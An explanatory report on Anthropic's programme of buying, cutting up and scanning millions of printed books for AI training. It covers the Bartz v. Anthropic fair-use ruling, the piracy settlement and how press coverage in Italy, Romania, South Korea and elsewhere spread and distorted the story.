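# The international backlash to Anthropic's destruction of books for AI training

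## What Anthropic did with the books and how it became known

Project Panama was Anthropic's internal name for a programme of buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the paper. Anthropic is an American company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in enormous quantities of existing text. The company started the programme in 2024, bought millions of books, many second-hand, and kept the scans in a digital library that supplied some of its training material. A US judge described the practice in June 2025. The name and many details of how the programme worked came out in January 2026, and criticism followed, first in Italy, Romania and South Korea and by that summer across much of the world. Booksellers, librarians and authors have objected on different grounds. Defenders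 reply that Anthropic bought common books lawfully and that the texts survive.

Most of the public evidence about the programme comes from one lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed it as a class action in August 2024. The best source is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a 32-page ruling in which Judge William Alsup described what Anthropic had done before deciding how much of it was legal. Alsup ruled before any trial and took the authors' version where the evidence conflicted. The two sides agreed on how the scanning worked, so his account of it is reliable.

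### Why developers want edited books

The web supplies plenty of text, but much of it is badly written. Alsup found that Anthropic became convinced books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. It came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly, for their well-curated facts, organised analysis and storytelling. One internal document described the target as the kind of "good writing" that "an editor would approve of". Both phrases appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), which also mentions an Anthropic employee's statement that books are better than web content. The authors' lawyers argued in their brief that fiction improves a model's prose and that mathematics and science books improve its coding.

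Greg Leppert of Harvard argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (2025) that a collection rich in nineteenth-century thought could be "immensely critical" for building AI agents that plan and reason.

Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without books, but it would have had to spend more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and computing.

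### From pirated files to paper

Anthropic's first large supply of books came from shadow libraries, websites that offer copyrighted books without permission. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Alsup found that Anthropic knew all these copies were pirated. He wrote that the company could have bought books from many places but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept the files.

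In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world". He had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, which borrowed its books from libraries. In the spring he sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements had he kept going, since another large technology company soon signed a licensing deal with a major publisher. Turvey's team instead wrote to book distributors and retailers, proposing to buy printed copies in bulk for a "research library".

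### One book's route through the process

Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude*, which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, says Anthropic bought books in batches of tens of thousands from retailers such as Better World Books, an American company, and World of Books, a British one. A typical book might be a used paperback. One court exhibit lists the "remaining" consumer stock at "BWB", presumably Better World Books, which suggests that the buyers worked through a dealer's inventory. Another is an email to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller. The exhibit's title does not show whether a sale followed, but it shows that Anthropic also looked for stock outside the United States.

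The paperback then went to a scanning contractor, which cut off its spine. Literary Hub, an online magazine about books, quoted a document that describes a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" and "production level scanners". Removing the binding and trimming the pages to size let the contractor feed loose sheets through the scanner quickly. A recycling company collected the paper afterwards.

Anthropic used destructive scanning, which Fortune (2026) defined as cutting the spine from a book, feeding the pages through high-speed scanners, and discarding what remains. Non-destructive scanning means photographing the pages of a bound book, which survives intact. It is slower because a person or a machine has to turn every page. In *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*, Edwards (2025) wrote that Anthropic chose cutting because it was the fastest method.

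Anthropic received a PDF of each book, with an image of every page and machine-readable text. For softcover books, the PDF included the front and back covers. The company built its own catalogue of titles and authors and put the files in a central store that employees called the "research library" or "generalized data area", intending to keep them permanently. Its finance staff discussed treating the books as a capital asset, like a building or a machine.

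Anthropic later used some of the books for training. Engineers chose sets of books from the library that they thought would help and made working copies. They removed page numbers and repeated headers, then converted the text into tokens, the short sequences of characters, each with its own number, that a model processes. Alsup recorded that two sets of scanned books, each a fraction of the whole, went into the training material for two models. Many of the books that Anthropic cut up may therefore never have trained a model that anyone used. Anthropic wanted a general library, with training as one of its uses, so the evidence in the ruling does not support Edwards's statement that the company destroyed the books "solely for the purpose of training AI".

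### How many books, and at what cost

No exact count is public. Alsup wrote that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on "millions of print books". According to Slashdot's summary, the Post put the spending at tens of millions of dollars. Neither figure shows how many titles Anthropic bought, or how many copies of each.

A more precise figure of 500,000 to two million books in six months has circulated widely. It comes from a contractor's proposal quoted by Literary Hub and refers to the amount of work Anthropic wanted to contract out. It does not establish how many books that contractor went on to scan, and it may not cover the whole programme, since Alsup referred to "service providers" in the plural. The document is probably the scanning proposal from a firm called Datamation that appears among the court exhibits, because the judge ordered the release of a passage in that proposal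 beginning "Anthropic is seeking".

The count is missing because of a January 2026 ruling on which redacted passages in the filings the public could read. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, by then in charge of the case, let Anthropic keep hiding the numerals in most of the totals but required it to release the units written out in words, so readers see "millions" without the figure in front of it. She reasoned that the scale of the project mattered to the legal dispute, while exact quantities still had some commercial value. The volumes and prices that Anthropic discussed for particular suppliers also stayed secret.

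### What Alsup decided

The first-sale doctrine, in section 109(a) of the US Copyright Act, allows the owner of a lawfully made copy to resell it, give it away or destroy it. Anthropic therefore needed no permission to pulp books it had bought, and it owed authors nothing when it bought used copies. But the doctrine does not allow the owner to make another copy, such as a scan. Anthropic relied instead on fair use, the rule in section 107 that permits some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

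Anthropic argued that it had used the books only for training, and that this use justified every copy. The authors answered that building a permanent library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with them on that point, so he judged the training copies, the scans and the pirated files separately.

Judge Alsup held on 23 June 2025 that the training was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a new purpose and did not replace them, and he compared the model to a reader who learns to write by reading. The authors objected that Claude would help to flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He also stressed that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. If Claude had done so, he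 wrote, this would be a different case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits, described the decision as the first to treat copying for AI training as a transformative fair use.

The scanning was also fair use, but for a different and narrower reason. Alsup treated it as a format change, because Anthropic had replaced a paper copy it had bought for its library with a digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search. He drew on older cases in which a court had suggested that an oil company might fairly copy a journal article onto microfilm to save room, and the Supreme Court had allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later. Anthropic had not altered the text, and there was no evidence that it had shared the scans outside the company. On this reasoning, the scans would have been lawful even if Anthropic had never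 trained a model on them.

The authors objected to the format change, saying they could have charged more for a digital copy than a used paper one costs. Alsup assumed this was true, and even that Anthropic would have bought digital copies if it had been unable to get used paper ones, but he held that copyright includes no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors also warned that digital files leak more easily than paper. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic meant to distribute the library or was unable to secure it, and added that authors could sue over any leak.

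Anthropic's destruction of the print copies, which later caused so much anger, helped it in court. Because the originals were gone, Alsup could say that each scan had replaced a print copy without increasing the total. In his final weighing, he found the scans fair because Anthropic had destroyed the print copies and had not redistributed the digital ones. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) also described destructive scanning as a key consideration. Keeping the paper would not necessarily have been illegal, since courts found fair use in the Google Books and home-recording cases even though the number of copies rose. But a company that keeps a book after scanning it has two copies after paying for one, which weakens its argument.

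Anthropic lost on the pirated files. Alsup held that building a permanent library from stolen copies was not fair use, whatever the company later did with some of them. Buying a book after pirating it would not remove the liability, he held, though it might affect the damages. He sent that part of the case to trial. He also declined to approve copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

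| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Slightly favours the authors | Favours the authors |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours the authors |
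| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

### Why the settlement paid only for piracy

The authors had proposed two classes of claimants, one for pirated books and one for books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and used in training. After the ruling, only the piracy claims were heading for trial, and the court certified the "LibGen & PiLiMi Pirated Books Class". The two sides settled before the trial. Their *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), filed on 5 September 2025, requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments.

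The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers far fewer books than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Some of those copies were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. The registration requirement matters a good deal to authors outside the United States.

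Nobody received a payment merely because Anthropic had cut up and scanned their book. But class members did give up their claims over Anthropic's past scanning of the listed books, as well as over the downloads and past training. The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, but expressly lets it keep the scans. An author whose novel was on the list thus got about $3,000 for the pirated copy and lost the right to sue over the scanned one. Authors whose books Anthropic scanned but which are not on the list received no money but kept their claims. The release covers nothing after 25 August 2025, gives Anthropic no licence for the future, and leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude produces.

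The payment settled claims over how Anthropic got the books. Press accounts, including the Associated Press's, often describe it slightly inaccurately as compensation for training on pirated books. In the agreement, Anthropic stated that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training material of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both, but he had also held that training was fair use, which left only the acquisition to be settled. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the authors' law firms, described the claims as being over "unlawfully acquiring books".

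Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on Monday 20 July 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), the Associated Press and Lieff Cabraser. Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, put the approval on the Tuesday in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), apparently by mistake. It also reported that several people had appealed, which can delay payments to authors. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are pursuing their own lawsuits, according to Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement*.

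### From the court file to the newspapers

The scanning had been public for seven months before most people heard of it. Alsup described it in his June 2025 ruling, but most of the attention went to the fair-use decision. A few readers noticed the passage about buying and scanning books. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted it on his blog, and two days after the ruling, Edwards wrote in Ars Technica that the details were "buried" in it. Alsup never used the name Project Panama.

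The name emerged from the exhibits. On 15 January 2026 Martínez-Olguín rejected many of the redactions the parties had requested and gave them until noon on 21 January to refile the documents publicly. The Washington Post published its report on 27 January. A day later the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch published *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026), and Tech Brew (2026) published its own report. Readers could now learn the dealers' names, the use of a cutting machine, the spending and the stated aim, to "destructively scan all the books in the world". They could also read an internal sentence in which Anthropic said that it did not want the work known, which Frank Landymore of the technology site Futurism made the focus of his article.

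Later coverage often gets this order wrong. At the end of July 2026, Fortune conflated the two disclosures and dated the name to the previous summer. Le360's *Project Panama* (2026), from a Moroccan news site, still called the filings "newly unsealed" on 6 August, more than six months after their release.

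## Coverage in Italy, Romania and South Korea in early 2026

Of these three countries, only Italy has a documented press reaction from the first half of 2026. The earliest traceable articles from Romania and South Korea appeared in August, although earlier ones may exist. No writers' union, publishers' body or library association in any of the three is on record as objecting between January and June, so the claim that the scanning shocked the cultural world there in those months lacks any named example.

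### Il Post's article of 9 February

The online newspaper Il Post published the first Italian report on Project Panama, *Per allenare i suoi chatbot Anthropic ha distrutto milioni di libri* ("To train its chatbots, Anthropic destroyed millions of books", 2026), thirteen days after the Washington Post broke the story. In the subheading, Il Post called the project *sconcertante* (disconcerting or bewildering) and added that it might be more legal than others. The article ran under technology, although the newspaper also has sections for books and culture.

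Il Post's article was milder than its headline. It said the books were "in effect" destroyed, because Anthropic had removed the spines to detach and scan the pages faster, but it did not mention the recycling. It contrasted this with Google Books, whose special scanners had left the volumes whole, so public libraries were willing to take part. Il Post called Google's method "respectful of the books" but much slower, and did not criticize Anthropic's treatment of the books more directly than that. It also suggested that buying used books and destroying them may have been "una mossa intelligente" (a clever move), because recent US rulings had accepted training on copyrighted books if the company obtained them lawfully, which left pirated copies as the risk.

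Il Post quoted two sentences from Anthropic's internal documents but no one outside the company, such as an Italian author or librarian. The Washington Post had quoted at least one critic by name, Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who runs a nonprofit for creators' rights. He told the paper that AI companies owed creators more than they had paid and called for "a reset across the AI industry". His complaint, which the Italian version left out, was about money and had little to do with the destruction of the books.

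### What changed between the court file and the Italian text

The most serious change was to Anthropic's denial about pirated books. Il Post wrote that, according to the documents, Anthropic was among the companies that had exploited shadow libraries, but that it "denies having used them". Anthropic had denied only using the books to train commercial models, and did not contest downloading them. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* kept that qualification. Without it, Italian readers got a flat denial of something a judge had established. Il Post made this worse by putting the accusation in the conditional ("ci sarebbe anche Anthropic"), which Italian journalists use for claims they have not confirmed.

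Il Post reported the $1.5 billion settlement and correctly explained that pirated sources are the unlawful ones. But if Anthropic denied using any, readers have to guess what the settlement was for, and might well conclude that the company paid it for cutting up books.

Il Post also attributed to "one of the founders" the sentence in which Anthropic said it did not want the work known. Landymore and Literary Hub, both working from the same Washington Post report, attributed it to a 2024 internal planning document. Landymore did quote a co-founder, but as saying that books would teach the models "how to write well". Il Post may have conflated the two. The difference matters a little, because a planning document is closer to company policy than a remark by a named executive, which is evidence of one person's attitude.

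Two other statements in Il Post are too strong. Il Post wrote that Anthropic had never spoken about the affair, which can be true only of comments to the press, because the company had defended its copying at length in court and won on the scans. The paper also said that no official data existed on the number of books and credited the estimate of "millions" to the Washington Post, although that word was already in Alsup's ruling.

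Il Post reported that Anthropic destroyed the books because it was faster, and that the project was probably lawful because training was fair use. The article's largest omission was that Alsup had judged the scanning separately, as a format change, and had counted the loss of the paper copies in Anthropic's favour.

### How the English-language press told it

American writers were mostly harsher in these weeks, but The Washington Post's headline was fairly neutral, describing a plan to "scan and dispose of" millions of books. Gary Price (2026) reposted the headline the same day, 27 January, in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* on infoDOCKET, a news site for librarians. American librarians who follow the site could have known of the programme from that date.

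Successive articles described the destruction in stronger terms. The court papers describe cutting, not shredding, but Landymore wrote that Anthropic had "shredded" the books and called what was left "eviscerated volumes". In February, James Folta wrote in Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* that the company was "shredding" books, then slicing, scanning and pulping them. He took his description of the machinery from Landymore rather than from the court papers.

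Unlike anyone quoted in the Italian article, Folta objected in his own name. He mocked the company for literally doing what its critics had long accused it of, "ripping off" books, and credited it with only "a flicker of shame" that had come too late. He complained about piracy and the machine-written "slop" he expected the books to produce, but hardly about the loss of particular copies.

Folta got the order of events backwards when he wrote that Alsup's "equivocating" ruling had created a loophole and that Project Panama "capitalized on that loophole". The project began more than a year before the ruling, so Anthropic bought and cut up the books without knowing whether a court would approve. Landymore misdated the ruling to August, but he reported that the judge gave Anthropic credit for not increasing the number of copies, a point Il Post had left out.

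The two retellings, both based on the Washington Post's reporting, also disagree about libraries. According to Literary Hub, Anthropic "spent a bundle" at libraries and at used bookshops like The Strand in New York. Il Post wrote only that Turvey first approached The Strand and several US public libraries, and that he ended up buying mainly from Better World Books and World of Books. The Italian wording is safer because it distinguishes approaching a seller from buying, and it matches Slashdot's summary of where the batches came from. Anyone who read only the Literary Hub account would have believed that public libraries had sold their books to be cut up, which is much more serious than a dealer selling surplus paperbacks.

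Other American accounts were drier. Friedman's *Anthropic possibly purchased 1 million print books* was written for people in publishing and did not mention destruction in its headline. She wrote that Anthropic had possibly bought a million or more books in English, but that the true number was unclear, and wondered whether it was still buying. She also named two suppliers that Il Post did not mention, the wholesalers Ingram and Baker & Taylor. Both mainly sell new books, so the Italian article's account of mostly second-hand purchases may be incomplete.

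Il Post was roughly right about the law, though it relied on the ruling on training. At least one American newsletter was less accurate. Tech Brew wrote on 28 January that buying and scanning printed books "sits in a murkier zone" than piracy. That was out of date for Anthropic's scans, which Alsup had held to be fair use the previous June.

The confusion between the scanning and the settlement also appears in a monitor of news about harm involving AI, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The machine-written summary in its entry, *Anthropic Secretly Scanned Millions of Books for AI Training*, describes the scanning as an "unauthorized use" that led to the lawsuit and the $1.5 billion payment, but the payment was for the piracy. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. The entry classes the harm as economic and lists workers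 and businesses as affected, but does not mention readers or libraries.

### The later Italian articles

By 21 May 2026 the blogger Paolo Dal Prato (2026) was writing on Substack that people had recently begun to talk about the scanning again. He credited Il Post with being the first in Italy to cover Project Panama, and said that a search for "Anthropic progetto Panama" now brought up a very long list of Italian articles, some of them exaggerated. He had seen the word "nazismo" used, and other pieces that avoided the word but steered readers towards the comparison. The comparison is presumably with the book burnings of 1933, though Anthropic wanted to keep what the books contained, while the organisers of the burnings wanted to suppress it.

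Dal Prato named none of these articles or their writers. His post is good evidence that heated coverage existed in Italy by the spring, and that at least one reader thought it excessive. It does not show how common the comparison to Nazism was, or whether any novelist, bookseller or librarian made it. A reporter who makes that comparison is describing a reaction or trying to provoke one, which is different from a protest by people in the Italian literary world.

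His other complaint was that Italian writers had ignored the ruling, which he found more interesting than the code name. As evidence, he cited a second search, "Anthropic books scanning", which returned very few Italian articles. He concluded that explaining the mechanism was probably less attractive than telling the story of Panama. The search is weaker evidence than it looks because, unlike the first, it contained no Italian word, so it would have favoured English pages whatever Italian journalists had written. A search for "scansione" and "libri" would have been fairer. His impression from reading the articles is better evidence, and Il Post's confusion about the two halves of the ruling gives it some support.

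Dal Prato had a personal reason to mind, because he had written about the ruling on his own blog on 11 July 2025, less than three weeks after Alsup issued it. His post explained in Italian how Anthropic built its dataset and what the judge thought of it, seven months before Il Post covered the scanning. As in the United States, the scanning drew little attention until its code name and an admission of secrecy became known.

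Dal Prato, though a careful writer, passed on a distorted number, giving the scanning proposal's range of 500,000 to two million books as an estimate of what Anthropic had bought. Literary Hub had already reported the proposal as if Anthropic had "hired" a contractor.

The earliest Italian expressions of regret from named people came just after this period and were mild. On 24 July, on a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin, Antonio Vetrò asked whether this meant that buying used books in bulk for training did not infringe copyright, and added a "sigh" about the books being pulped. Maurizio Borghi replied that he too was sad to see books reduced to feed for "stochastic parrots", a common gibe at language models, but that US courts considered it fair use. Giancarlo (2026), replying in the same thread, went straight to a new Indian judgment that also favoured AI training.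 They were discussing the law among themselves and, despite their regret, accepted that Anthropic had probably acted legally.

### Romania and South Korea

The earliest traceable Romanian article, *Anticariatele au ajuns să aibă vânzări uriașe* (Jucan, 2026), appeared on the news site HotNews.ro on 17 August 2026. It reported that second-hand bookshops were making huge sales for a reason that did not please the sellers. Jucan wrote that it might sound like "the scenario of a dystopia", but investigations already showed AI firms buying books, scanning them and destroying the copies. He did not expect his readers to know of the practice. This is consistent with the story having made little impression in Romania before the summer, though a short item may have appeared in January or February that few people noticed.

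The first traceable report in South Korea came four days later, when the American edition of the business daily Herald Economy published *앤트로픽, 책 수백만권 사재기해 절단까지* by 문이림 (Moon Yi-rim, 2026). The headline says that Anthropic hoarded millions of books and even cut them up. The word for hoarding, *sajaegi*, is unflattering. Koreans also use it for publishers who buy up their own titles to push them onto best-seller lists. The objection in the headline came from an American civic group, which wanted the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

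Korean publishers did not object until October, and their reasons were specific to Korea. The Korea Daily's *Mysterious Bulk Purchases in Korea Spark AI Training Fears* (2026) reported on 11 October that suspicious orders for used books in the country had raised fears that AI companies were buying them to scan and discard. A week later, *美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?* (조기용 [Cho Gi-yong], 2026) added a second cause, that Anthropic had illegally downloaded works by Korean writers, including the Nobel laureate Han Kang and the novelists Hwang Sok-yong, Kim Ae-ran and Kim Young-ha. By 22 October, publishers were asking for compensation and stronger copyright protection, according to *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree* (Lee, 2026).

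Cho wrote that the downloads had come to light "belatedly" and that publishers were growing more wary as a result. If there had been a Korean outcry in the winter, an October report would probably have mentioned it. The complaint about the downloads also rests on court records, while in October the link between the Korean orders and any AI company was still a suspicion.

Early coverage in languages other than English also appeared outside these three countries. On 9 June, La Prensa (2026), a newspaper in Panama, ran a feature on Anthropic's "secret operation" to buy, scan and destroy books. It credited the Washington Post's investigation, published more than four months earlier, and used the verb *desmembrar* (to dismember) for what happened to the books.

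## How the anger spread worldwide in summer 2026

The worldwide controversy began with an article that 404 Media, an American technology news site, published on 21 July 2026. The article reported that AI companies in general seemed to want old printed books and that a data firm was offering to buy them in bulk, but it added little about Anthropic. Within a week, a post about the story had spread widely on X, and Elon Musk, who owns the network, had replied to it. Journalists then went back to the January documents, which included the project's code name, a reference to a cutting machine and an admission that the work was secret.

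### From 20 to 27 July

SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), a long essay on a British blog, starts its account of the revival with the settlement's final approval on 20 July. The approval was probably a minor cause, because the settlement was about pirated files and Snopes, in *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including rare titles?*, traced the rumour to an article 404 Media published the next day. But later writers could cite the settlement's recent date and enormous sum, and some wrongly linked the money to the destruction of books instead of the piracy.

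404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* was about ISBNdb, a company that claims to run the world's largest book database. Its website offered to find printed books for AI developers. It promoted books from before 2022 because they contain no machine-written text, which can make a model worse if used for training. ISBNdb also warned customers about their image: "'AI company destroys two million books' is not a headline that generates sympathy." Booksellers had been reporting strange bulk orders since April, and the sales page seemed to explain them.

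The first retelling, Toohey's (2026) *AI companies are buying up old books*, was fairly light. Writing on the blog Boing Boing on 22 July, Toohey reported that ISBNdb was offering between 1,000 and a million books at a time, and enjoyed the irony of AI companies avoiding their own "slop". Three days later, Futurism ran a much more alarming headline, calling the old books "antique" and describing their destruction as happening "at Incredible Scale".

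The post on X followed on 26 July, according to SmarterArticles. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press) identified the account as Hedgie in *AI巨头成“焚书”祸首？* (2026). Emanuel Maiberg, who wrote the 404 Media article, complained in the site's *Behind the Blog* that the story had gone "mega viral on X" mostly through "an engagement farming account" that misrepresented his article and did not properly link to it. He probably meant Hedgie, though he did not name the account. None of the three sources gave a view count.

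Musk replied on 27 July, according to *这次，马斯克都看不下去了* ("This time even Musk can't stand it", 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times). He wrote that he had asked SpaceXAI, his own AI company, to keep rare books in a library and scan them without cutting off their spines, which suggested that SpaceXAI was scanning printed books too. The Global Times treated the reply as a rebuke to Anthropic. Cailian Press interpreted it as an attempt to protect himself, and its headline said he was rushing to clear his name.

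Both readings are plausible, because Musk both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. Fortune reported in May that he had leased the company his supercomputer three months after calling it "evil". Either way, his reply assumed that rare books were in danger, and it gave editors a famous name for their headlines. SmarterArticles estimated that dozens of outlets rewrote the story within 72 hours, many of them using one another as sources.

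According to 404 Media, ISBNdb took down its pages about AI training on 30 July, citing the backlash. The company denied ever having bought, scanned or sold a book for that purpose and called the offer "a test of market interest". It had an obvious reason to say so, and its denial does not settle whether it had any customers, but a sales page is weak evidence that it did. TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity?* nevertheless told readers that ISBNdb "ships up to a million books anonymously to AI labs", presenting the offer as something the company was already doing.

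### How the story looked in different countries

Euronews published *Project Panama* (2026) in its culture section on 5 August, with a headline about Anthropic "secretly" destroying millions of books. The article appeared the same day in at least seven other languages, including Italian. Its summary described the court documents as "recently unsealed", although they had been public since January. It also listed Anthropic's steps as buying, destroying and scanning the books, which puts the last two in the wrong order. The next day, the Moroccan site Le360 made the same mistake about when the documents were unsealed.

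Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, released a four-minute video on 6 August. Beierlein and Le Nguyen (2026) introduced it in *Why is Anthropic destroying millions of books?* by asking whether the books' contents were "lost forever". The text survives in Anthropic's scans, but the public cannot read them.

*Burning the Past to Build the Future* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 10 August in the Washington Monthly, an American political magazine, presented Anthropic as devouring old books for the human writing that its own technology was making scarce. Like Deutsche Welle, the magazine used the present tense, but the internal documents that Snopes reviewed date from 2024 and cannot show whether the scanning was still going on two years later.

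Fire, the image in Gonzales's title, was popular that summer. The Week, a British magazine, illustrated its article with a picture of a robot burning a book with a laser. Chinese writers used *fenshu* (焚书), "book burning", a word their readers associate with the First Emperor's destruction of books in 213 BC.

China also produced some of the most careful writing on the subject. Huxiu, a business and technology site, republished two pieces that went against the prevailing anger. The first, AppSo's *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), roughly "Reborn as a Consumable at Anthropic", adapts a stock title from Chinese web novels about reincarnation. Its narrator is a novel that hopes to teach AI about human feeling. It expects to be placed in a scanner with a V-shaped cradle, but is cut apart by a hydraulic cutter and wakes up as a PDF that no model may ever read. The satire describes the ruling accurately,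 including that destroying the paper helped Anthropic in court, and adds that there was no evidence the company had destroyed it for that reason.

In the second piece, *“AI焚书”，其实是个误解* (2026), 字母榜 (Zimubang) argued on 19 August that "AI book burning" was a misunderstanding. Zimubang thought people were angrier about what the cutting symbolised than about any damage so far. The image of a blade cutting through a spine combined fears about jobs, copyright and technology companies, at a time when 63% of American adults already thought AI was developing too fast. If rare books were at risk, Zimubang wanted public rules, such as a register of rare titles and a right for public institutions to buy first. Zimubang also complained that a month of headlines had produced hardly any new facts. That is nearly true of the news about Anthropic, but unfair to 404 Media, which had just followed a shipment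 of books to Amazon.

On 17 August, Willison summarised how 404 Media had persuaded a bookseller to hide an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an order of around 1,000 books placed in July through the online marketplace Biblio. The books ended up at an Amazon facility, which Zimubang located in Las Vegas. Workers there said the project scanned books with their spines cut off. Until then, Anthropic's had been the only documented case. Two days after Willison's summary, *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (Ryan, Summers and Yu, 2026) carried an interview with Maiberg on American public radio.

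The story reached Romania and South Korea only in the second half of August, and Euronews did not link to a Romanian version of its article. In Italy, Il Post had already covered the story in February, before the Euronews translation appeared.

### What changed in the retelling

As the story spread, the press described the books as increasingly rare. 404 Media had first written of "old, printed books", and ISBNdb's offer covered anything from before 2022, including recent paperbacks. By 29 July, Midlane (2026) had written in *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them*, on the left-wing British site Novara Media, that the biggest AI companies were buying "antiquarian books en masse". On 7 August, The Week stated the claim as fact in the headline of Newkey-Burden (2026), *AI companies are destroying rare books*, and TechRadar called the books "ultra-rare".

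The Jerusalem Post went furthest, crediting 404 Media with reporting that AI companies were destroying "millions of rare books". This combines two separate stories. Anthropic bought millions of books, but no public document shows that they were mainly rare. The rare titles came from booksellers' accounts of more recent orders, often from buyers they could not identify. SmarterArticles made the same criticism in October, and Piper, in *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*, found that the phrase did not fit what booksellers were describing. 404 Media was itself inconsistent, putting "rare" in quotation marks in its newsletter of 7 August but not in the headline of its Amazon investigation ten days later.

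Some writers also claimed that the books were destroyed to keep others from using them. Cailian Press wrote that companies shredded the books to stop the data from getting back onto the market, and TechRadar wrote in a headline that they destroyed books "so nobody else can read them". Anthropic cut the books for speed, and nothing in the court record suggests that it wanted to keep them from other readers.

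The figures also became less accurate as the story spread. 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly), in *巨头毁书，被罚101亿* (2026), ran a headline saying that a giant had destroyed books and been fined 10.1 billion yuan. The sum is the $1.5 billion settlement, which was neither a fine nor compensation for destroying the books. The article itself correctly called it a settlement and acknowledged that nobody could confirm the loss of rare books without a published list of titles. It raised the concern that a company trying to scan everything would have no way of recognising a rare book. But it also put the number of destroyed books at about two million, apparently from the top of the range in the contractor's proposal.

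Snopes rated the rumour "mostly true" after dozens of readers asked about it. It confirmed that Anthropic had bought and cut up millions of books, but could not confirm that other companies had done the same or determine what Anthropic's buyers meant by "less common" books. Media Bias Fact Check's *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including uncommon titles?*, which lists other organisations' verdicts, repeated Snopes's rating with a weaker warning that the evidence did not show that *all* the books were rare. Snopes had not established that any of them were.

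The worst errors are in the machine-written entries of the OECD's monitor. The monitor separates hazards, which might cause harm, from incidents, which already have. OECD's *AI Companies Accused of Destroying Books for Model Training, Prompting FTC Scrutiny* (2026) reports campaigners' warning that the practice "could" destroy the world's last copies of some books, but the explanation below it describes the harm as "realized, not just potential" and classes the event as an incident. The title is also premature, because the campaigners had only asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate.

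Three more entries have similar faults:

- OECD's *AI Companies Destroy Rare Books for Model Training* (2026) states as fact that the practice "has led to the loss of irreplaceable cultural artifacts". It identifies none.
- OECD's *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* includes "rare works" among the millions of books Anthropic destroyed, and repeats the earlier mistake that the scanning led to the settlement.
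- OECD's *AI Companies Destroy Physical Books to Train Language Models* calls the destruction "legally mandated". No law required it. Alsup counted the loss of the paper in Anthropic's favour, and the software seems to have turned an advantage in court into an obligation.

### Petitions, a complaint and a senator

Campaigners mostly addressed American institutions. A Change.org petition posted on 29 July, *Make destroying vintage books for AI a felony* (2026), called on the US Congress to act. It was loosely drafted, with one passage asking for strict rules to make "libraries and custodians" preserve books lawfully, although the complaint was about AI companies. There is no sign that Congress took it up.

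The European proposal came a day later, on 30 July, and attracted very little support. *Stop Destroying Books for AI data* (Geonov, 2026) was posted on the online forum of the European Citizens' Initiative, a formal procedure in which a million signatures oblige the European Commission to respond. Anyone can post an idea on the forum before registering an initiative. Geonov wanted the practice blocked and "severely punished", and asked for advice and help. He argued that Alsup's ruling had led data brokers to buy antique books from European bookshops and destroy them abroad, but nobody had shown that this had happened. By 29 November no initiative had been registered, and the page had 1,263 views, three votes and one comment, from a student of AI who found Anthropic's conduct "inhumane or disrespectful".

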